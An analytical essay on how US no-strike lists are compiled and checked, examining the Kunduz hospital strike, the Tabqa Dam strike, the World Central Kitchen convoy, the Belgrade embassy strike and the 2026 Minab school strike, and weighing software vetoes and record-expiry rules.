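If a charity opens a surgical hospital in a provincial town where American forces are fighting, somebody first has to tell a US command that it exists. The report may come from a soldier, an allied army, an embassy or the charity itself, and the Joint Chiefs expect some reports to arrive by fax, phone, email or personal visit. In the 2009 version of their guidance, they warned that street addresses were "of little use" and asked for satellite-navigation coordinates for the centre and corners of the site, and an estimate of how long the occupants would stay.

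An official then nominates the hospital for the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the central US military database of sites and units. The nomination should give the hospital's name, coordinates, outline, number of staff and working hours. Anyone without access to MIDB sends these details to the regional command's No-Strike Coordinator. If the hospital is in danger, the command can list it before anyone has verified it. This is sensible because a mistaken veto that lasts a few days will usually do less harm than an attack on an unlisted hospital.

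An analyst also has to characterise the hospital, which means recording its function. MIDB has a five-digit code for each function, and 43410 stands for hospitals. Staff produce the first draft of a no-strike list by searching MIDB for protected codes, so they will miss any site that carries only a military code, like the school in Minab.

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the verification of these codes, and the regional command looks for other errors. The Joint Chiefs name the familiar ones:

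- coordinates that mark the middle of the city instead of the building;
- several identification numbers or names for one site;
- an identification number attached to the wrong name;
- the wrong function code.

If the no-strike list gives a hospital the coordinates of the city centre, a search of the list around the hospital's real location finds nothing. The protection applies instead to whatever stands in the city centre.

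The command must also compare the no-strike list with the joint target list and the restricted target list whenever any of the three changes. The joint target list contains military targets. The restricted target list contains valid military targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, such as using a particular type of weapon or getting a particular officer's approval. The Joint Chiefs insist on keeping the restricted list separate from the no-strike list because no-strike sites, unlike restricted ones, are not lawful targets. If a hospital is inside an army base, the base goes on the target list and the hospital on the no-strike list. Both records may share an identification number, so staff must tell them apart by the function code.

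The regional commander approves the finished list after lawyers, civil affairs staff and coalition liaison officers have had a chance to comment. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs also allowed the commander to approve the set of codes and the automated search instead, and every site the search found then counted as approved. New hospitals reach the list faster that way, but the list can include entries that no senior officer has looked at.

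The command must then distribute the list to every level below it. Most users get it through MIDB. Units and allies not connected to MIDB get it by email, web page or military message, and they may be working from an old copy.

It is less clear how old an entry itself may be. The 2009 version required commands to update the list at least once a year, but under the corresponding paragraph of the 2015 version, each command sets its own timing. Planners should use imagery less than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver, when they estimate the damage from a strike, but according to a footnote this is not a standard for refreshing the database. If planners have no target list or area of interest, analysts work through towns in order of importance, starting with the national and regional capitals and reaching village clinics last.

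### What the list covers

The Joint Chiefs sort protected sites into two categories:

| Category | Main examples |
|---|---|
| I (most sensitive) | Hospitals and clinics; schools and universities; religious and cultural sites; embassies; aid organisations; refugee camps; prisons; dams; plants that could release toxic chemicals |
| II (less sensitive) | Homes and hotels; markets, stadiums and parks; power, water and transport facilities; police stations; banks; food stores |

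Category I makes up most of the core that every no-strike list must include. Homes are in Category II and outside the core, so an ordinary apartment building may have no entry on the list, although the law still forbids an attack on it. Without an entry, its protection depends on the collateral damage estimate. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs also put buildings of unknown function in Category II, so an unidentified building counted as civilian by default. By contrast, an air-defence crew under "weapons free" may fire on an unidentified aircraft.

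### Who can take a hospital off it

A hospital can lose its protected status if the enemy uses it for a military purpose, such as storing weapons. The Geneva Conventions require the attacker to give a warning first, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and protection ends only if the enemy ignores the warning.

The command then adds a second record to MIDB with a "hostile" code, takes the hospital off the no-strike list and puts it on a target list. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may do this, unless a higher authority decides otherwise, and the command must record the time and the reason. The defense secretary or the president can change whole categories. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function after 12 months, the command should have analysts remove the protected record from the database. They should keep the case under review, but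 if the hospital reopens after that record is removed, MIDB may still list it only as a military target.

This is close to a hard veto, but the Joint Chiefs make exceptions for urgent attacks. Forces can strike without waiting for the list to change if the strike is time-sensitive and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site, or if troops are taking fire from it. In those cases the officer who wants the strike can also decide that the list no longer applies, so the entry is only a warning.

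In the last step, staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack, including targets that appear during an operation. Their software can show protected sites as a map layer, but the no-strike process in the 2015 version relies on people to make the comparison and act on it. It does not require software that blocks the attack.

### One aimpoint, three answers

The result of checking a target against a no-strike list depends on how the database describes the site. An entry may contain a single point, the outline of a building or the boundary of a whole compound.

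A hypothetical hospital compound measures 240 metres east to west and 160 metres north to south. The main building, 80 metres by 40, stands in the middle, and the database point marks its centre. A proposed aimpoint falls on a small ward 100 metres east and 60 metres north of that point. The table compares two possible rules, one that blocks any aimpoint within 100 metres of the recorded site and one that blocks only aimpoints inside it.

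| What the database holds | Distance from the aimpoint | 100-metre rule | Inside-only rule |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Centre point | 117 m | Allows | Allows |
| Outline of the main building | 72 m | Refuses | Allows |
| Compound boundary | 0 m (inside) | Refuses | Refuses |

The inside-only rule works only if somebody has outlined either the whole compound or both the main building and the ward. If they have marked only a centre point, even the 100-metre rule would allow an attack on the patients in the ward.

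A larger distance would catch more of these cases but would also protect more of the enemy. If fighters held a house 30 metres outside the compound's northern wall, a 100-metre rule measured from the boundary would bar any attack on them. US policy is less strict. The Joint Chiefs state that a protected site nearby does not by itself rule out an attack on a lawful target, but the commander has to weigh the likely harm to the hospital. An absolute veto would therefore have to cover only the protected site itself, perhaps with a small margin for error, and the damage estimate would govern attacks on nearby targets.

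The size of that margin should depend on how analysts obtained the coordinates. The Joint Chiefs suggest recording coordinates to a thousandth of a second of arc, or about three centimetres in latitude, but extra digits do not make a position accurate. The Joint Chiefs rank stereo imagery as the best source and warn that coordinates from images with 5-metre or 10-metre resolution are not good enough for automated damage-estimation tools.

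People can also miss a match because two systems record the same location in different formats. One may use degrees, minutes and seconds, and the other a military grid reference. A six-digit grid reference identifies a square 100 metres across, which could contain both a clinic and the police station next door. Someone comparing the two formats under pressure will probably not see that they describe the same building. Software can convert between them instantly if someone has entered both locations.

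### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. It was the first major city to fall since they lost Kabul in 2001 (Dawn, 2016), and American advisers were helping Afghan forces retake it. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma hospital in the city. In its own review, published in November 2015, MSF said it had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US and Afghan authorities again on 29 September. The hospital had 105 patients on the night of the attack. According to MSF, it was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on, and the charity's flags were on its roof.

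Afghan forces asked for an air strike on a building that the Taliban had occupied, and the US Special Forces team with them supported the request. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, later identified the building as the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service. It stood about 400 metres from the hospital, according to US Central Command (2016), which published a redacted version of the military's investigation.

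The aircraft was an AC-130U, a gunship that circles a target and fires cannon from its side. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that it took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and that its crew had not prepared properly. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the short notice was also why the aircraft's systems did not have the no-strike data, according to the Press Herald. On the way to Kunduz, an important communications system failed, so the crew could not exchange information with several headquarters or receive the no-strike list electronically.

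Campbell described the misidentification at a press briefing in November 2015. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where some of their targeting systems were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from it. The crew then searched for a building that matched the Afghan forces' description and picked the hospital. When the gunship later moved closer, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew had seen the equipment fail once, did not believe it, and stayed with the hospital. This was the opposite of the Patriot crews' error in 2003, when they trusted a screen that was wrong. The American commander on the ground could see neither building.

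About a minute before firing, according to Campbell, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram air base that they were about to attack and gave the building's coordinates, which were those of the hospital. The headquarters had the no-strike list, with the hospital on it, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched. The broken video and data links added to the confusion. The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m.

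Hospital staff and other MSF personnel were soon phoning and texting anyone who might stop the attack. Central Command's summary memo puts the first warnings to US officials at about 2.19 a.m. Because of the fighting around the city, the officials did not know at first who was attacking the hospital. The message went through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander understood what the gunship was firing at and stopped the strike at about 2.38. On these timings, about 19 of the attack's 30 minutes came after the first warning. Campbell said the aircraft had already ceased fire by 2.37. According to MSF's review, the attack lasted much longer and ended between 3 and 3.15 a.m.

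The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. When the US report came out, Doctors Without Borders (MSF) gave a final figure of 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. MSF's count is the better one to use because the investigators' death toll was a minimum from the early weeks.

Afghan officials claimed that the Taliban had overrun the hospital, but Dawn found that no evidence of this had emerged. The claim would not explain the attack in any case. The investigators concluded that neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew the building was a hospital, so nobody had decided that it had lost its protection. The exceptions for urgent attacks played no part, because the forces never found the hospital's entry on the no-strike list.

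### Discipline and remedies

The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Their commanders suspended some, removed one officer from command and issued reprimands, but nobody faced criminal charges. Central Command accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but argued that the term "war crimes" usually applies to intentional acts. MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation.

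The military paid condolence money to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Campbell also ordered changes to how forces in Afghanistan chose and checked targets:

- Staff verified the coordinates of MSF's hospital and similar sites.
- Crews had to have the no-strike database on board before take-off.
- More than 9,000 personnel received extra training on the rules for using force.
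- MSF received contact details for the US command centre in Afghanistan.

Loading the database before take-off addresses the most obvious failure. If the gunship's crew had seen a hospital symbol over the building in their sights, they would probably have asked about it. But Central Command does not say that the aircraft's software blocks fire on a listed site, so the remedy appears to be a better warning. The crew also still need a working radio to learn about a clinic listed after take-off.

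The direct contact would help only after an attack had begun, but it could save many lives. If MSF's first call had gone straight to someone who could order the gunship to stop, most of the firing might never have happened.

### Tabqa Dam, 2017

The people who wanted to strike the Tabqa dam in Syria apparently knew it was a protected site. The dam holds back the Euphrates upstream of Raqqa, and Islamic State fighters controlled it in March 2017. Dams are in Category I because a collapse can drown people far from the fighting. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that the dam was on the US no-strike list, and that a secret American special operations unit called Task Force 9 had struck it anyway on 26 March 2017 with some of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal.

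According to the newspaper, specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency had advised against bombing the dam. The task force bypassed the normal approval process by using an emergency procedure, on the grounds that it was defending allied Syrian fighters. One heavy bomb failed to explode. The others wrecked equipment that controlled the flow of water, and the reservoir began to rise. The two sides agreed to a brief truce so engineers could make repairs, and an air strike then killed three of the workers.

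Central Command confirmed using three 2,000-pound bombs but said that they had hit only the towers attached to the dam, and that analysis had shown little risk of structural damage to the dam itself. The dam did not collapse, which is consistent with that analysis, but one bomb did not explode, and the damage to the machinery was itself dangerous.

The Joint Chiefs' own rules include the self-defence exception, so it is not clear that the task force broke them. If the allied fighters were taking fire from the towers, the 2015 version would have let American forces shoot back without first changing the dam's status. The exception is reasonable for a squad pinned down by a sniper in a school, but much less so for dropping a 2,000-pound bomb on a dam, because the danger to the squad may be small compared with the danger to the towns downstream. The rules require that forces acting in self-defence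 use no more force than a decisive response needs, but under this procedure the unit that wanted the strike made that judgment.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

A database of buildings does not protect aid workers on a road, so humanitarian organisations notify armies of their movements in advance, giving the route, the time and the vehicles. Each notification is in effect a protected-site entry that moves and expires after a few hours.

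On the night of 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone fired on three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in central Gaza. It hit them one after another within about five minutes and killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed the movement with the Israeli military, and the cars had just left a warehouse where the convoy's lorries had delivered food.

The Israeli military's inquiry, published four days later, found that the drone team had seen a gunman on one of the lorries and had concluded that Hamas fighters had moved into the cars. One operator thought a passenger was carrying a rifle, but it may have been a bag. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it in the dark. Details of the agreed plan had not reached the people who ordered the strikes. The military dismissed two officers and said the attack had violated its procedures.

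Mark Binskin, a retired head of the Australian armed forces, reviewed the case for his government because one of the dead was Australian. He found no sign that the Israelis had knowingly attacked aid workers. He also noted that the convoy's armed local guards contributed to the mistake. So the drone team probably saw a real weapon. They drew the wrong conclusion from it, and the notification that could have corrected them was elsewhere in the organisation.

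### What a veto in software would have changed

At Kunduz, software could have checked the crew's coordinates against the no-strike list in either of two places. If the headquarters at Bagram had typed them into a program that held the list, the program would have found the hospital in well under a second. A 100-metre margin would have blocked an attack on the hospital and still allowed one on the intended target, about 400 metres away. But the crew gave the coordinates only about a minute before firing. For a refusal to work as a veto, the crew would have had to wait for a reply, and the headquarters would have had to get one to them with half the communications broken.

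The other place for a check was the gunship, where a fire-control computer could, without a radio link, have compared the guns' aimpoint with the list and refused to fire. The list was missing that night, so the result would have depended on what the software did without one. If it had treated a missing list as an empty one, it would have found no match and allowed the attack. If it had held fire, the hospital would have been safe, but the crew could not have helped troops in real danger until somebody supplied the data or authorised them to proceed without it. The designers would also have had to allow for position errors. The gunship's sensors had been 300 metres out earlier that night, and with an error like that the computer could have placed the hospital in a field and found no match on the list.

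Better matching would have made no difference at Tabqa, since the entry was apparently known. Software that followed the Joint Chiefs' rules to the letter would have accepted a claim of self-defence and released the weapon. It could have discouraged such claims by recording who made them and requiring a second officer's agreement. The entry would have become a hard veto only if someone senior had removed the self-defence exception. The 2015 version lets the defense secretary limit the self-defence authority in the rules for a particular operation. A sensible limit might have let troops return fire at the towers with small weapons but required the regional commander's approval for heavy bombs. The allied fighters would then have borne more of the risk and might have had to retreat.

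To protect the World Central Kitchen convoy, the software would have needed the movement plan in a form it could compare with a moving car's position. It could then have blocked any strike within a strip along the agreed route during the agreed hours. If the army had entered the plan correctly and the cars had kept to it, the software would have blocked the first missile, and the drone team would have learned whose cars they were watching. A Hamas vehicle on the same road would have had the same protection until those hours ended. But the team had seen a gunman and believed they were watching fighters. If their commander could have overridden the block on that evidence, it might have delayed the strike by only the few minutes needed to get approval.

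## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US targeting data still described the building as part of the naval base next door, so the school was probably not on the no-strike list, unlike the hospital at Kunduz, which was listed but whose entry nobody found in time.

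### Belgrade, 1999

An American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times (2026) attributes the mistake to outdated maps and poor tradecraft. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases that reviewers consulted still listed it at its old address, so they did not object to the target. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

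George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work but had suffered "as our work force has been spread thin".

The embassy strike resulted from two mistakes: CIA officers identified the wrong building as the arms agency, and nobody had entered the embassy's new address in the databases. Current databases would have exposed the CIA's error. At Minab, a single out-of-date record seems to explain both why the school was on the target list and why it was missing from the no-strike list.

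### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base. Later images show that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, and that a nearby clinic got its own wall between 2022 and 2024.

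The school's exact opening date is unclear, but Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* dates the conversion to more than a decade before the attack. The school was one of more than 30 called Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), which Iran set up for families with close ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town, but all were civilians.

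In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. According to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), the analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Other analysts reportedly reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

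The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, the official database from which staff draft no-strike lists. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

Before the war, officers at US Central Command drew up the strike coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to the New York Times, the agency's "target coding" labelled the school as a military target. Intelligence officers should check old data of this kind against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

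The imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up, and may well have shown the school's entrances and play area. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also say that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images. Newer imagery would have helped only if whoever reviewed it had checked the building's current use.

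### The attack and the death toll

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., the staff in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools were closing. Many pupils were still waiting when the first missile hit.

Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, quotes an injured teacher who put the first explosion at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Other witnesses gave slightly later times, and some reports mention a third missile. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school the same day. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

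The commentator dolos notes in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that the impact was right in the middle of the building, so the missiles did not stray. Someone had chosen the school's coordinates as an aimpoint, and any check on that aimpoint would have examined the school.

Published death tolls differ:

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airwars, counting victims identified by name | at least 157 | 123 |
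| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Senators' letter, citing press reports | at least 175 | about 120 |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because they are based on individual names and, in the prosecutor's case, on DNA tests. They are not fully independent, since Airwars started from the prosecutor's list for many victims and then looked for other sources on each one. The prosecutor's total includes an unborn child and replaced the earlier official figure of 168. Cohen probably mistook that earlier total for the number of children. Cohen's figures leave only 14 adults among the dead, although the prosecutor and Airwars each count 26 school staff.

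### Why a perfect lookup would have found nothing

Staff draft the no-strike list from the protected codes in MIDB, so they would have missed a building with a military code. Any later check of the aimpoint against the list would have found no match, and the attack would have gone ahead by default. Neither more precise coordinates nor a rule that no officer could override would have helped.

A wide safety margin around sites on the no-strike list might have helped protect the school if another nearby site had been listed. The clinic beside the school is the obvious candidate, but no published account says whether the US military had listed it.

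This is a common-cause failure in its purest form. In practice, two lists usually share some of their errors and not all of them. Suppose that 1,000 proposed targets include 20 civilian buildings with military codes, and that a separately compiled no-strike list catches 90 percent of them. Two get through. Now suppose that a share *s* of the 20 is certain to be missing from the no-strike list too, because its compilers relied on the same wrong records. The expected number of missed vetoes is

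20 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1].

| Share of errors common to both lists | Missed vetoes |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 20 |

An overlap of only a tenth of the errors nearly doubles the number of missed vetoes. Improving the lookup does little about this. At 50 percent overlap, raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 percent only reduces the missed vetoes from 11 to about 10, while halving the overlap reduces them to between six and seven. Money would therefore do more good spent on a second source of information than on faster matching.

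The Minab school was easy to identify without relying on a code in an American database. Semafor reports that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

Public maps omit many village schools, and an army that knew targets were checked against them could label a barracks as a school. A match should therefore stop the attack until an analyst has looked at the site, but it should not protect the building permanently.

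### Did the school have a no-strike entry?

No published account places the school on the no-strike list. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. That is consistent with both the military code and the story of the 2019 note, which would have mattered less if the school had already been on the list.

The evidence is still indirect. MIDB can hold both a military record and a protected record for the same site, and the Joint Chiefs' rules require commands to compare their lists for such conflicts. If the school also had a protected record, the failure would have been in that comparison. But the officials who described the other lapses to reporters have not mentioned such a record.

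The remedy depends on whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was not, the military needs better ways to find protected sites. If it was, the military needs software that blocks a target as soon as two records for the same building conflict.

Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press it was well known there that the no-strike list was out of date. He was speaking about the list in general, not Minab. His account makes it more plausible that the Minab school was missing from the list, and other schools in Iran may have been missing too.

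### The warnings before the strike

According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, CNN reported in July that the senior commanders who bypassed the warnings had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", but did not want to delay the lists significantly at the start of the war.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, and that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

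The warnings were about old records in general, and nobody has reported an alert that the building was a school. The Minab entry was probably one of many with the same warning, and the officers who approved the list could have dismissed them all in a single decision. A warning that applies to a large part of a list does not help anyone pick out the dangerous entries.

CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. The senators' letter repeats the account but is not separate evidence for it. The account matches what other outlets have reported about the age of the data.

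US doctrine also gives commanders an older, slower safeguard called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check that the information behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, but The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

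### An expiry date as a veto

A hard veto on old records would block any target whose record had passed a set age until an analyst rechecked the site. The rule would need no information about the school because it uses the record's age, which the software already had.

Under the Joint Chiefs' 2009 rule, buildings of unknown function count as civilian. A simple safeguard could be to have a building's military code lapse to "unknown" after a certain time. An old target would then be protected automatically until someone showed that it was still military.

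Everything then depends on which date starts the clock. With a limit of two years, the Minab record would have fared as follows:

| The clock starts at | Age on 28 February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last update of the database entry | more than 10 years | Blocked |
| Date of the imagery | about 7 years | Blocked |
| Last review by an analyst | not public | Unknown |

Letting a review reset the clock on a target record without new evidence is dangerous. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after 2019 (Kaine, 2026). If each of those reviews had reset the clock, the record might have looked current on the day of the strike. A reviewer under pressure could also renew hundreds of records in an afternoon without opening an image. The clock should therefore run from the date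 of the newest evidence, and an analyst should have to attach that evidence to renew the record.

The block would also have to require analysts to enter a building's current function in MIDB before they could clear an expired target. The 2019 analyst noticed the school, but the finding had no effect. Under this rule, an analyst who recognised the school would have removed the target by entering the school in MIDB.

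Even so, a block only requires someone to check the site. Several people looked at this one between 2019 and 2026 and either missed the change or failed to record it. A school with a painted sports field and three gates onto the street should be easier to recognise than most, especially for an analyst checking whether the building is still military. But an age limit can't guarantee that the next reviewer will notice the change and record it.

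How strict should the limit be? Suppose, purely for illustration, that half a percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. After *t* years without a check, the share of records that are wrong is 1 − e^(−0.005*t*). For 1,000 targets whose records are all of the same age, that gives:

| Age of records | Share now civilian | Targets out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 days | 0.1% | 1 |
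| 2 years | 1.0% | 10 |
| 7 years | 3.4% | 34 |
| 13 years | 6.3% | 63 |

If the records were 13 years old, a two-year limit with careful checks would remove at least 53 of the 63 errors. Tightening the limit to 90 days would remove up to nine more, but analysts would have to check every site about eight times as often. Most of the benefit would come from removing very old records. In Syria in the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder, some target data was 10 or even 20 years old.

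### What the delay would have cost

No source says how many of the first day's targets had expired data or how long rechecking them would have taken. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. Hypothetically, if 400 of 1,000 targets needed a two-hour check, 50 analysts working 12 hours a day would finish in about a day and a third. If all 1,000 targets needed four hours each, the same analysts would take almost a week.

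A week's delay matters much less before a war than during one, and the senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning this war. If commanders had started the checks when they began planning, the block might not have postponed the first strike at all. But the analysts would have had to put other work aside, and a sudden increase in activity on Iranian sites might have been harder to keep secret.

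An expiry rule would rarely delay strikes on targets found during the fighting, because a missile launcher that a drone has just spotted has a record only minutes old. Delay is more serious for these targets, since a launcher may drive away in an hour and an air-defence radar left standing can get a pilot killed. The rule would mostly affect fixed buildings, like the one in Minab, which will still be there the next day. Newswav counts at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound besides the one on the school, so the attack on the base could have gone ahead while an analyst checked the school building.

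The military could also set different limits for different targets. A radar in the open is unlikely to become a school, but an office block on the edge of a base might. Commanders would be tempted to put every urgent target in the more lenient class, so someone outside the strike planning staff would need to decide the classes in advance.

An old target record should no longer permit an attack, but an old no-strike entry should stay in force and go to an analyst for review. If no-strike entries lapsed after two years, a hospital could lose its protection because there were too few analysts to review its record. Under this rule, some former hospitals would remain protected after an enemy had moved in, and a commander who wanted to attack one would have to show that its use had changed.

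The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. What counts as feasible is open to argument when a target is urgent, but rechecking a fixed building during weeks of planning seems plainly feasible.

### How much was the software to blame?

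Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake. Semafor's sources argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than the analysts did.

The incorrect record was years older than the Maven Smart System's use in this war, and the 2019 note did not reach the database because of missing links and manual data entry. Kaine describes the first targets as coming from "preselected lists". If the school was already on one, Maven's recommendation algorithm may have had no part in choosing it. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has shown whether the school was one of its suggestions or came from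 an older plan.

Other writers put more weight on speed. An essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, a Dutch activist group, agrees that a chatbot did not kill the children. It argues that people failed to update a database and that "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

The Belgrade strike partly rebuts that argument, because it shows that this kind of mistake can happen without speed. The CIA prepared that target by hand, and the error still got through. But a staff that prepares targets faster will use more old records in the same time, and its analysts will have less time to examine each one. CNN's sources describe this problem when they say that analysts could not update everything before the strikes.

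Bloomberg gave a third account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. It reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, which it did not do. Work on a target that might once have taken hours took minutes. This version of Bloomberg's report comes from *Bloomberg раскрыл роль ИИ в ударе США по школе в Иране*, a summary by Zvezda, a Russian military television channel with an obvious interest in American failures. The summary also quotes a Palantir representative as saying that the company was not responsible for identifying flaws in the information.

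If Bloomberg's report is right, staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. This is worse than knowing there is no check, because people who know they are the last safeguard have a reason to look harder. Bloomberg's report is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that senior officers received warnings and dismissed them, unless the two reports concern different people. Junior staff may have assumed the system would catch bad data while their commanders cleared its alerts to save time.

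Together, the accounts suggest that people made the error, the software failed to correct it, and the pace left others little chance to do so. Better AI could have caught the error by comparing the target with public maps or recent images. But the platform had already produced a correct warning about the age of the data, and commanders went ahead.

### Fewer people to check

A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Hegseth had sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at Congress's direction. Bryant, who led a branch there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists.

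The record was already wrong before the cuts. The fence had been up for about nine years when Hegseth took office, and the centre had existed for two of those years without anyone adding the school. It is unknown whether the centre's staff would have checked Minab before the war. But the cuts removed one of the few groups whose job was to look for protected sites rather than targets. Such a group is the best defence against a common-cause failure if it works from its own sources.

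The shortage of targeting staff was long-standing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Priorities also played a part. The New York Times reported that the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to the Iranian navy, which became a main target once the war began.

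Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and staff must follow stricter procedures when refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say Maven does not remove targets itself, so the new flags are still warnings, similar to those commanders reportedly bypassed in February.

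Maven also cannot correct the official database, MIDB. If an analyst sees a flag and removes a school from one strike list, the school may still be coded as military in MIDB, where the next planner will find it.

### The unreleased investigation

*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April. Central Command kept the report for further review, and a US official told Cohen it did so because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

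After a major strike, analysts complete two quick damage assessments, and the DIA then normally reviews all the available imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this third review by early July. The US official replied that the formal investigation had replaced it, but one source insisted the two could have run at the same time. There is a reasonable case for keeping the DIA out of an inquiry into its own data, but its analysts are also the ones who would have to find similar errors in other records.

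Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, according to the same sources. Commanders still striking Iran therefore could not use the interviews to avoid a similar mistake.

The senators demanded the full report and a public version by 20 July. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August on how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. President Trump conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details less than a month after a 2021 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul.

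According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by early December.

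## Collateral-damage limits, from the US method to Gaza

Most homes are not on a no-strike list, so the people in them depend for protection on the collateral damage estimate and on the casualty cut-off, if the rules for the operation include one. Software can compare the estimate with the cut-off without error, but knowing how many people are in a building is much harder, and whoever sets the cut-off can change it overnight.

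### Five questions before an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff organise the American method around five questions. In shortened form, they are:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
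5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

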